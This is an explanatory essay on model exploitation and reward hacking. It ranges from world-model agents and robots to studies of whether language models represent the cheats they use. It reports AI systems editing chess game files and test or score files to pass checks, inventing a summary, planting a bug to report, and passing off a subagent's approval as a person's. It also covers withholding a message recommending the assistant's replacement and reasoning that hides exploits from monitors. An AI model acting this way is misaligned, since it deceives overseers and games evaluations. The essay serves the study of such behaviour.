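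The linear network would be the easiest place to test this, by running both training methods with and without the scaling and then switching on the extra numbers that prevent underflow. If backpropagation's accuracy on new images stayed near 92% with the scaling, that would support Byrnes's claim even for a gap whose effects the formulas partly capture. If it rose to around 96%, the protection would be limited to faults such as Rowhammer, which the formulas don't capture at all.

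A program could produce the second kind of fault without faulty memory by monitoring the network's internal values and flipping a bit in the error, the output or the stored answer whenever a chosen pattern appeared. By the argument above, evolution strategies should make the pattern more common wherever the flip improves the measured score. Backpropagation should ignore a flip in the stored error, but might get stuck if the flip made the output match the answer.

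Scoring the search on a physical device would be slower, but the scores could include effects that no experimenter had planned. Zhao's chip takes about 1.5 seconds to settle after each change of pattern. Measuring one set of slopes by nudging its 10,000 regions one at a time would take over four hours, and 100 rounds would take about 17 days. A genetic algorithm with fifty candidates would need only 75 seconds per generation, so a run of 5,000 generations, as long as Thompson's, would take less than five days.

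## How planners exploit errors in their own models

A planner also relies on a description to score its search, because it compares imagined actions by the values its world model predicts. The search favours actions whose value the model overestimates, just as evolution favours whatever the test scores too highly, such as the bare wire at Sussex. The planner has only the model to go by, so it can't tell a good action from an overestimated one. Researchers use the term model exploitation for choosing actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

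The indifference argument does not rule this out, because it covers real gaps that the model omits, while model exploitation involves opportunities that exist only in the model.

### A thousand worthless actions

Suppose that a planner can choose among a thousand actions, all truly worth 0. Its model predicts a value for each, and the errors ε are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The errors average 0, but the planner takes the action with the highest prediction, and for a thousand such errors

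E[max(ε₁, …, ε₁₀₀₀)] ≈ 3.2

The model therefore predicts about 3.2 for the best-looking action, which delivers 0.

Searching more actions makes this worse. The highest prediction is about 1.5 with ten actions and about 4.9 with a million, but the planner still gets 0. A faster computer therefore leads the planner to larger errors, though it can't help the planner find a gap that its model leaves out.

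Planning with a faulty model can still help if the actions differ in true value. If the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, the model predicts about 4.6 for the action it ranks highest, and the planner gets about half of that on average, or 2.3. A random choice would average 0. If the errors are three times as large as the differences in true value, the model predicts about 10 and the planner gets about 1.

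### Missed gaps and phantom gaps

A planner's model can omit a real gap (a missed gap), such as the memory fault that a chess program leaves out, or include one that doesn't exist (a phantom gap), as when a model predicts that a box will jump into the robot's open hand.

Trying an overrated action tends to reveal the model's error. The planner in the example takes the action that looks best, observes 0 and corrects its prediction. The next-best action then looks worth about 2.9, but it also yields 0. If each failure corrects only the prediction for the action just tried, the planner has to try about 500 overrated actions before none looks better than 0. It needs to try fewer if its model generalises from one failure to similar actions.

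The model underrates the other 500 or so actions, so the planner never tries them. If a memory fault made one of them worth 5 but the model predicted −1, the planner would not find out. Learning from its own choices therefore removes phantoms but leaves missed gaps in place, unless the planner explores on purpose. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) mentions a family of methods that favor areas where the model is uncertain, so the agent goes there. Such an agent visits more phantoms at first, but it might also find a gap that its model missed.

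A phantom usually makes the planner do worse in the real world, so it is not an exploit there. But developers often train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) inside a world model and measure success by the policy's score in that model. In that case, the phantom is an exploit of their test.

### The agent that cheated in its dream

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains the best-known example. It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of more than 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die, so the second network could stand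 in for the game.

An evolution strategy trained a controller with 1,088 weights entirely inside this "dream", and the researchers ran the controller in the real game only to test it. The search was therefore blind in the ordinary sense, but it used a world model to score candidate controllers.

In early attempts, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired during some of the dreamed games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in Doom. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

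They made the tricks harder to find by adding randomness to the dream through a setting called temperature. The averages below come from their test of controllers that they had trained at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

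Random play scored 210 in the real game, slightly better than the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the dream. But at a temperature of 0.10, the dreamed monsters never shot, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have survived, so evolution did not select for dodging. The low real score at that temperature comes from a danger missing from the model, so the vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation. Randomness helps against such tricks because a trick that depends on an exact prediction fails in many of the noisier dreams, while dodging works in most of them.

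### Ensembles and short rollouts

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces talk of "exploiting" a model's uncertainty back to at least 1996. Around 2018 and 2019, researchers who trained neural networks inside learned models settled on two main remedies for this problem.

One remedy was to train several models, called an ensemble, and distrust predictions on which they disagree. If four models have independent errors, averaging them halves the typical error, and the best-looking of the thousand worthless actions appears to be worth 1.6 instead of 3.2. But models that learn from the same data tend to share mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all four, that action still appears to be worth about 2.6. A 2020 method called MOReL went further by treating highly uncertain steps as dead ends. This protects a planner from many opportunities that exist only in its model, but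 it also steers the planner away from unfamiliar places where it might find a missed abstraction gap.

The other remedy was to keep rollouts, or imagined sequences, short and to start them from situations the agent had actually reached. A model that predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99 gets five steps in a row right 95% of the time, but a hundred in a row only 37% of the time.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such remedies have limits. It calls a model exploitable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B in the model but lower in reality. Suppose the available policies include a continuous range in which every action probability can vary a little. If the model and reality rank these policies differently, and the policies don't all score the same in either, the paper proves that such a reversal exists, even among policies close to the best. The theorem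 doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether a planner will find it, and the paper accepts that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter.

It therefore also asks how far ahead a planner can look without a reversal larger than some tolerance ε. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in any probability that the model gives for what happens next. The planner is safe up to an effective horizon of

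H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

steps. (The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which each further step counts for less.) With ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that is off by at most 1% is safe for 11 steps, and looking 101 steps ahead requires errors of at most 0.01%. Planning about ten times as far thus takes a model that is a hundred times as accurate.

The paper also proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a faulty reward but badly on the intended one. Not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation.

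### Robots that train inside video models

Many robot systems now learn inside video models, which predict what a camera would show after each movement. Practice in such a model is cheap and breaks nothing. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Dreamer 4 (2025), which trained an agent to play Minecraft inside a model learned mostly from recorded play. According to the survey, errors build up along the paths the policy comes to favour, because the policy chooses which sequences the model generates. It adds that if the model stays fixed while the policy changes, the model fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. *World Models* (2026), another survey, considers methods that compute gradients through the model even more vulnerable to its errors, because the model's internal structure then shapes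 each update.

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) reports clear phantoms from training a humanoid robot to pick up a box by its handle. The first model learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot. In one imagined sequence, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

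Amigo and colleagues then ran these policies on the real robot, where the tricks could not work, and retrained the model on the results. They repeated this seven times and collected another 4.4 hours of data, after which the two tricks no longer worked in the model. In effect, they used the policy's search to find bugs in the model. The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts. A policy that only imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7, a difference too small to tell which was better. A policy trained wholly inside a smaller and less accurate model failed all ten times.

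A second set of experiments, in *PlayWorld* (2026), suggests that many phantoms come from training data with too few failures. It compared video models of a robot handling objects on a table, one trained on six hours of human demonstrations, which mostly show success, and another on up to thirty hours of the robot's own play, which included many slips, collisions and missed grasps. The most common error in the models trained on human data was predicting success where the real robot failed. Policies trained inside the demonstration model tried to "hack" it, and their success on the real robot fell. Training in the play model raised real success rates by up to 65%.

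In *PlayWorld*, some policies that exploited the model and learned nonsensical actions still did well on the real robot. The researchers suspect that these policies also learned useful skills, and that the situations that triggered the nonsensical actions never came up in reality. With prolonged training, though, policies could keep returning to a few highly rewarded imagined situations while their real success declined. *PlayWorld* therefore suggests using trials on the real robot to decide when to stop training.

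*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined updated forms of the older remedies. Its imagined sequences often start near the decisive moment of a task, such as just before a grasp, so fewer errors build up before it. After a first stage of training, the improved policy collects new data, which is used to retrain the video model. The method was tested on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of robot tasks. Every training method could use 2,500 sequences from the benchmark itself for each set. Starting from a policy that had seen one demonstration per task, *WoVR* raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier world-model method reached 50.9%, and training directly on the benchmark reached 44.6%. On the longest tasks, *WoVR* raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%, while the earlier method gained nothing. *WoVR* also used a better video model, so this comparison doesn't separate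 the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. *HaWMPO* (September 2026) still described robot policies that exploit their world model's biases, and proposed a separate model to limit the effect of false predictions on training.

### World models written as programs

In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on a language model writes its world model as an ordinary program, so that a wrong prediction can be traced to the assumption that failed, which is hard to do with a neural network. The program predicts the next screen of an unfamiliar game from the current screen and an action. A checking tool replays the whole recorded history through the program and lists every wrong prediction, and the agent rewrites the rules that caused them. A search algorithm then looks for a plan inside the program. The system carries out the plan one action at a time and drops the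 rest at the first wrong prediction, so that the agent can revise the program before going on.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to work out the rules themselves. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions the player takes compared with people playing for the first time. The language model Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with ordinary coding tools and 99.2% with Schema.

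To see which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and ran the ten hardest games with another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The full system scored 72.9%. Its score fell most, to 52.4%, when it no longer stopped a plan after a wrong prediction. In one game, each refueling station worked only once, but the agent's program treated stations as reusable and predicted fuel at ones that were already empty. Without the stopping rule, the agent continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of its actions came after a wrong prediction within the same plan.

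Replaying the history matters because a repair can introduce new errors. Without that check, one agent revised its program to fit the current level better, and the program's agreement with the full history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The score without the check was 62.3%.

Stopping a plan when a prediction is wrong can also reveal effects the program missed. In one level, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue when the agent's plan triggered a colour-changing mechanism that the program had left out. If the plan had avoided the mechanism, the program could have matched every recorded step and still lacked the effect. Schema's agents can also plan experiments to test a mechanism they don't yet understand.

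### When the evaluator malfunctions

Besides the errors in a model's predictions described so far, a planner can also go wrong because the machine miscalculates the value of a prediction. In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant described this with a simple agent program. For each possible plan, the program works out the world that would result and computes that world's utility. It keeps the plan if this utility is higher than the best so far, and after checking every plan, it carries out the one it has kept.

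Suppose that utilities should lie between 0 and 1. But when the computer evaluates the description of one strange world, w, the pattern of memory accesses flips a bit, and the result is 999,999,999. The program then carries out the plan that leads to w, although nobody has altered the code and the agent has not tampered with anything.

Flipping a single bit could have an even larger effect. In 64-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. If a plan's score changed this way, no other plan could beat it, so the program would keep that plan until the search ended.

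A critic objected that the agent would not want this to happen. The fault appears only when the computer evaluates w, so even the faulty evaluator would assign the proper values to a world in which the agent keeps it and a world in which the agent has a repaired one. It should rank the second higher, because there the agent goes on to pursue what its designers intended. An agent that thought about this would therefore repair its evaluator. The critic thought the argument confused what a fault makes possible with what the agent is trying to do.

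The first participant agreed that an agent that had not yet found w would prefer the repair. But the search evaluates w, gets a huge number and keeps the plan without first comparing X with Y. The agent doesn't need to want a malfunction for this to happen. Its chance to repair itself in time depends on thinking of the general problem before its search reaches w. A more powerful agent would probably think of the problem sooner, but it would probably also reach w sooner.

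Another critic pointed out that a search which only calls the utility function gets results but no information about the hardware that produced them. To look for a hardware fault, it would need the hardware's design. This is a good reason to think that the search can't work its way towards w. It can still keep w if it happens to evaluate it, because the call returns whatever the real machine computes. The planner is then running a blind search scored by a real machine, and it depends on chance as any blind search does. Most flips would crash the program or change something irrelevant. If one description in a trillion triggers a useful flip and the planner evaluates a billion, its chance of finding one is about 0.1%.

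This is still an exception to the indifference argument, which assumes that the machine computes expected utility correctly. The planner's model omits the hardware fault, which then creates a phantom. The planner doesn't benefit from the phantom, because w is worth only what the intended utility function would assign to it. For everyone else, w is an arbitrary world and could be terrible.

The first critic suggested redundant hardware, extra checks and several differently compiled copies of the program. A version that takes little extra computation is to evaluate the winning plan again on another machine before acting on it. A random flip would almost certainly not recur, and a flip that w reliably causes on one chip would probably not occur in the same place on another. But this does not help if the evaluator is a neural network that has learned to judge some worlds wrongly, because every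 copy gives the same wrong answer. *PlayWorld* reports this kind of error in vision-language models, which interpret images and text, when they were used to judge the robot's progress. Their false judgements often destabilised training, so the researchers instead used a simpler measure of progress trained on demonstrations.

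## Whether trained models represent the exploits they use

In Schema, the world model is a program that anyone can read. Most language-model agents have no separate world model. They plan, but training produced whatever they plan with by strengthening what scored well. An agent that cheats on a test may therefore have predicted that the cheat would pass and chosen it for that reason, or it may be repeating behaviour that training often rewarded in similar situations, much as the Sussex circuit does what selection fitted it to do.

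The two come apart when the agent's information changes. Take a coding agent that rewrites a test file, and suppose it learns, from a source it has reason to believe, that rewritten files no longer count. Let

D = P(cheat | the agent believes the gap is open) − P(cheat | it believes the gap is closed)

D is 0 for a pure habit and equals the first term for a planner that cheats only because of the predicted result. If the rate falls from 40% to 10%, most of the cheating depended on the prediction, and the rest came from habit or disbelief. Researchers have rarely measured D directly, so the debate relies on four weaker signs.

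### Four signs and how they mislead

Success on the first observed attempt is ambiguous evidence that an agent represents an exploit. Luck is a poor explanation if random behaviour would find the exploit only once in 10,000 tries, but the agent has usually made earlier attempts in training. Over ten million training episodes, random behaviour would find the same exploit about a thousand times, often enough for reward to reinforce it. Failure is ambiguous too, because a planner can represent an abstraction gap and still get one detail wrong.

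We can test whether a planner represents a gap by moving or closing the gap and checking whether the planner adapts. A planner that represents the gap should stop exploiting it once it closes, while one that exploits it through a quirk copied by outer selection should continue. However, a model trained on many versions of a test can adapt without representing the gap, because it may have learned a separate habit for each version, including the one where cheating fails. Richens and Everitt's theorem lets us infer a causal model from adaptation only if the agent responds well to every local change, and an experiment covers only a handful. An agent that doesn't adapt may still represent the gap but not have noticed the repair.

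An agent that exploits a new gap of a kind it has practised on can't be relying on a habit specific to that gap. It may still be relying on a general habit, such as producing whatever a checker will accept, which would transfer without any prediction about the new gap. Transfer also depends on ability, since an agent that can't get far enough into a task to find the gap won't exploit it.

A model's internal or stated description of an exploit is less direct evidence than it looks, because a model can recognise a cheat as a reader would, without that recognition having caused anything. *U-Space* (2026) gave models 100 pairs of answers, covering 33 ways of cheating, as if the models had written them. One answer in each pair gamed the stated scoring rule and the other did the task. The models never chose to cheat, so any internal difference between the two answers reflects how the text reads.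 The measure also missed exactly those cheats that don't look strange. Stated reasons have a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, compares some stated reasoning to a defence attorney's, because it argues for a conclusion the model has already reached through a hidden shortcut.

A description counts for much more if changing it inside the network changes what the agent does.

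### Planning in an agent trained without a world model

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on planning itself in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps, without an explicit world model. Its network has three layers, each laid out like the board, and goes through three rounds of computation before every move.

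The researchers used linear probes to look for two predictions about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. A probe takes the 32 numbers g that a layer stores for a square, computes the score wₖ · g for each possible answer k (the four directions and "never"), and picks the answer with the highest score. Probes given the network's numbers did far better than probes given only the board.

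Across the whole board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent built several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It sometimes replaced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans became more accurate.

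They then edited the plans. They built levels with a short path and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. Using the rule

g ← g + wₖ

they added the "never" weights to squares on the short path and a direction to the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% for random edits of similar size. In levels where the agent had to push a box the long way round, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. During training, these plans also emerged together with the ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

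"Model-free" therefore describes how the agent learned, not what it learned. A blind process produced an agent that chooses moves partly by their predicted consequences, and the indifference argument applies to those choices as it does to a chess program's. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in another kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan. Their study supports the claim that training can produce the machinery for planning, but it involved no exploits, so it doesn't show whether a given cheat uses that machinery.

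### How the cheating looks from outside

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had language models play chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview and o3, often edited the game state or other files instead of losing. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lack that training, tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

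The hint suggests that the older models already had the skill, and that the reasoning models differed in thinking of the idea unaided. We would expect this if the reasoning models had worked out that they were losing and looked for another way to win. But reasoning models have usually practised on many tasks that involve files and commands, and a habit of editing whatever file stands between them and a result would produce the same behaviour.

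METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in June 2025 that frontier models had cheated on its tasks and, when asked, said that this was not what the user wanted. This is evidence that they had not misunderstood the request, but weaker evidence that they represented the exploit while using it, because a model rereading its transcript can recognise a cheat as another reader could. Outsiders also have limited means of checking METR's account. It mainly concerns o3, and METR released only three of the coding tasks, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026).

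They built a wider and fully public set of eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, an agent has to complete tasks described in text files, but one file is empty, and the checking program tests only the answer's format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article it had never seen. In the transcript, the model encounters the gap before it cheats, so the natural reading is that it represented the exploit.

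Another setting controls for simple habits. An email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. In the control version, the message recommends replacing the assistant in Slack, a workplace chat program. An assistant that ignores all product recommendations would treat the two alike, so the researchers subtract the rate at which it withholds the control message from the rate at which it withholds the other. However, they count a negative difference as 0, which pushes the result upwards. With 100 trials of each version and a true rate of 50% in both, chance alone would produce an average "cheating rate" of about 3%.

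To see what training contributes, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Cheating rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Since training had concentrated on mathematics and code, the increase in sales and customer service looks like transfer. The researchers can't tell how much of it comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning. Some of the earlier models also got stuck in the harder settings before they could cheat.

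The study also varied how much the models reasoned. More reasoning should reduce cheating if cheating is instinctive and reasoning tends to be well-intentioned, but increase it if cheating is purposeful. All six models cheated more at the high setting than at the low one, though the error bars overlapped for three of them and every model had at least one setting where the rate went down. Both Claude models cheated at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other level. Neither explanation alone fits all of these results, but a mixture of instinctive and purposeful cheating would.

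Instructions point the same way. Telling the models not to use the specific exploit brought cheating close to zero in the sales setting, where the usual trick was to log an invalid sale, but reduced it much less in coding. A well-practised habit ought to be harder to switch off with a sentence, and coding is where these models have practised most. (There is another possible reason. The coding tasks contained a test with a wrong answer in it, and a model might treat that test as part of the specification.)

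### What is active inside a model while it cheats

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, watched cheating develop during training. They gave programming problems to two small models, with three and four billion parameters. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but nobody told them to.

Both models overwrote the tests from the first steps of training, but this mostly failed because their own solutions didn't pass the new checks they wrote. After about ten steps they switched to solving the problems honestly, which rarely succeeded because the problems were hard. From about step 25 they overwrote the tests again, this time with lines that only printed a message, and this soon became their main strategy. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. Capping the number of honest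 solutions that counted towards learning made the models return to overwriting tests sooner.

Wu and Tang call the early rewrites failed hacking, but a model that understood the gap probably wouldn't write a test that its own answer fails. The first rewrites may have been ordinary test code of the sort that programmers add below a solution. If so, the models already had a harmless habit, and blind search turned it into an exploit. Wu and Tang think instead that the models learned what counts as a pass from the honest attempts in between.

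They also looked inside. From 60 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described an easy but illegitimate solution, they computed an average difference in the network's internal state,

d = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the states for the two sentences of a pair. The score h · d then measures how strongly this "shortcut" direction is present in any later state h. It rose along with the cheating. A randomly chosen cheat outscored a randomly chosen honest attempt 97% of the time, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style managed 51% to 57%, little better than a coin toss. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the cheating less closely, and Wu and Tang infer that these models represent it mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking.

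As in *U-Space*, the direction might only reflect that the finished code looks like a shortcut. Penalising the direction during training suppressed cheating, but penalising any reliable marker of cheating would do the same. Removing the direction while the model writes better tests whether the cheat depends on it, and this suppressed cheating less robustly.

Evidence from larger models comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it averages over a thousand prompts how a small change in the layer's state h_ℓ affects the network's final state at that point in the text and later:

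J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Applying this matrix to the state at one moment gives a list of words that the model is disposed to say then or later, even if it never says them.

During an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" while it typed the false values. In another case, the model looked for a bug in an operating-system kernel, found none, and planted one to report. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In a third case, the model had a subordinate agent approve its action and presented this as a person's approval, while the lens showed "fake" and "fraud".

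These readings were taken while the model was cheating, so they are stronger evidence than its answers to questions afterwards. However, they are selected cases, so they don't show how often models cheat without such words appearing. They also show that the model had classified the act, but not necessarily that it chose the act because of the result it predicted.

For the score file, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives only readings of the model's internal patterns, but it also describes an experiment on another behaviour that changed those patterns. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo. When it only had to continue the passage, it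 still wrote fluent Spanish. Such a well-practised skill doesn't pass through the patterns that the lens reads, and the full paper warns that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not either. Researchers could run the same kind of test on the score file by removing the patterns for "manipulation" and its neighbours and checking whether the edits stop.

A cheat can also be both trained and represented. Anthropic examined a model that its developers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The lens showed "reward" and "bias". Here training installed both the exploit and a description of it, so proving that a cheat came from training does not prove that it is blind. The case is weak evidence about how often ordinary training does the same, because the developers trained this exploit deliberately.

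Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) includes an intervention during cheating. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and extracted the internal pattern for each emotion. They then gave the model programming tasks it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to sum a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then identified a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and faded once the tests passed.

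Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern made cheating more common across a set of similar tasks, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer, so the patterns influence cheating. In some runs, strengthening "desperate" raised cheating while the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. But "desperate" describes the model's situation, not the gap. The pattern could make a planner more willing to accept a shortcut it has found, or it could trigger a learned response to repeated failure. The discovery about the test lists is better evidence that the model represented the gap, because the shortcut depended on a fact about those particular tests.

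### Exploits that go unstated

Models often use information that their written reasoning doesn't mention. In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed six kinds of hint in prompts and checked whether reasoning models disclosed using them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models did so in well under 20% of the cases where they used a hint. Training on correct answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but the improvement then levelled off. Models that learned to use planted reward hacks also didn't mention them, although nobody had trained the models against a monitor.

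*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies what it calls silent reward hacking with a program-repair task. A model receives faulty code and the tests that the repaired code must pass. The model can pass the tests without fixing the bug by writing a table that maps each test input to its expected output, while its reasoning describes a search for the bug. The experiment counts how many solutions are such tables, and how many of those come with reasoning that also contains table code. The second count would miss reasoning that describes the table in ordinary words, so the experiment also uses a language model as a judge.

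According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Turpin and co-authors trained models in 2025 to state in their reasoning which cues influence them. A model that learns to do this may already have had that information but not reported it. The training may instead have created the information, or taught the model to mention any cue in the prompt, whether it used it or not. Prompts with a cue that has no effect on the answer would help separate these possibilities, because a model with real access to its own reasons should leave that cue out.

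How much a model discloses about an exploit depends heavily on how hard the exploit is. METR (2025) found that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. The survey that describes Turpin's work similarly distinguishes complex hacks, which tend to show up in the reasoning, from direct ones, which often don't. A likely explanation is that a model doing a long calculation has to store intermediate results, and the written text has the most room for them, while copying an answer from a hint doesn't require storing any.

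A model may therefore represent an exploit without stating it. Anthropic asked Claude to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", but the text contained only the sentence. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal states and found that signs of reward hacking often appear there before they appear in the output, though it used a single benchmark. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also point out that, for most of the frontier models they tested, developers publish only summaries of the reasoning or none at all. A model may have stated an exploit in reasoning that nobody outside the company could read.

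When a model's reasoning doesn't mention an exploit, that can still be evidence that the model uses it out of habit rather than representing it. Suppose the reasoning mentions many-step exploits 95% of the time when the model represents them and 20% of the time when they are habitual. Someone who starts with even odds and finds no mention of a many-step exploit should then favour habit by 16 to 1 (80% against 5%). For a one-step exploit, the figures might be 15% and 5%, so finding no mention would shift the odds only to about 1.1 to 1. The planted hints in the Anthropic study were mostly easy to use, like one-step exploits, so the models' failure to mention them is only weak evidence of habit.

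## Blind testing and reasoning compared on the same software and hardware

Computer security allows a more direct comparison than transcripts do, because people have used both blind search and reasoning to look for flaws in the same programs. Many software flaws are abstraction gaps. A programmer assumes that a counter will stay small or that a list will never be empty, and some input makes the assumption false. Fuzzing, the standard automatic way to find such inputs, is a blind search. A language model can instead read the code and work out which input would break it. Like a planner, it predicts outcomes from a description, although it usually runs the program to check.

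### How fuzzing works

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, such as small image files, and a harness, which is a short program that feeds them to the code under test. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored input and mutates it, for example by flipping bits or joining it to part of another input.
2. It runs the program on the result and records which branches of the code ran.
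3. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer stores it for further mutation. Otherwise it throws the input away.
4. If the program crashed, the fuzzer reports the input.

Suppose a program reads a file only if the first four bytes hold a specific 32-bit "magic number". A blind guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries, which takes 50 days on average at 1,000 runs a second. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, a correct first byte makes the program run new code, so the fuzzer keeps that byte and works on the second. This takes about 256 guesses per byte, or 1,024 for all four, if the fuzzer always changes the right byte. If it changes one random byte of a 100-byte file each time, it needs about 100,000 runs, which take less than two minutes.

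Programs often compare all four bytes in a single instruction, so the fuzzer gets no feedback when its guess is partly correct. Engineers can split the comparison into single bytes when they compile the program, or have the fuzzer copy the expected value from the comparison into the file.

Symbolic execution calculates inputs instead of guessing them. It treats the input as an unknown x, collects the conditions x must meet to follow a given path through the program, and passes them to an equation solver. If the program continues only when 3x + 7 = 1,000, the solver returns x = 331. But every branch can double the number of paths, so forty branches can produce about a trillion paths. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), competitors in a 2014–2016 contest for automatic bug finders used both fuzzing and symbolic execution. Language models may now handle large programs better. *LLM-Based Agents for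 Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes one system that covered 115–233% more code than KLEE, a symbolic executor, on twelve real programs.

Because a fuzzer runs the program on a real machine, it can trigger hardware faults that the solver's formulas leave out. But coverage shows only which code ran, not which values it handled, so a fuzzer may run a faulty line many times without getting closer to the value that breaks it.

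### Flaws that fuzzing had missed

In 2024, an agent called Big Sleep, built on the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a flaw in the database program SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024), which developed the agent with Google DeepMind, had given it a recent code change and asked it to look for related mistakes. The flaw was in a function that did not handle −1, a special value in a field that normally holds a column number, so it wrote outside its own memory.

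The usual fuzzing harnesses had missed this flaw because they left out the faulty component or contained an older version of it. The team then ran a fuzzer on the right program, with the relevant keywords in its starting inputs, and still found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. Coverage seemed to be a poor guide to this flaw. The team thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as the agent, because most of the inputs their own fuzzer tried were text that SQLite rejected as invalid.

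Big Sleep's reasoning was also less precise than its success suggests. Its initial hypothesis was vague, and its test triggered a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. It explained the flaw clearly only after the crash. The model had narrowed the search to a promising part of the program, but finding the bug also took some luck.

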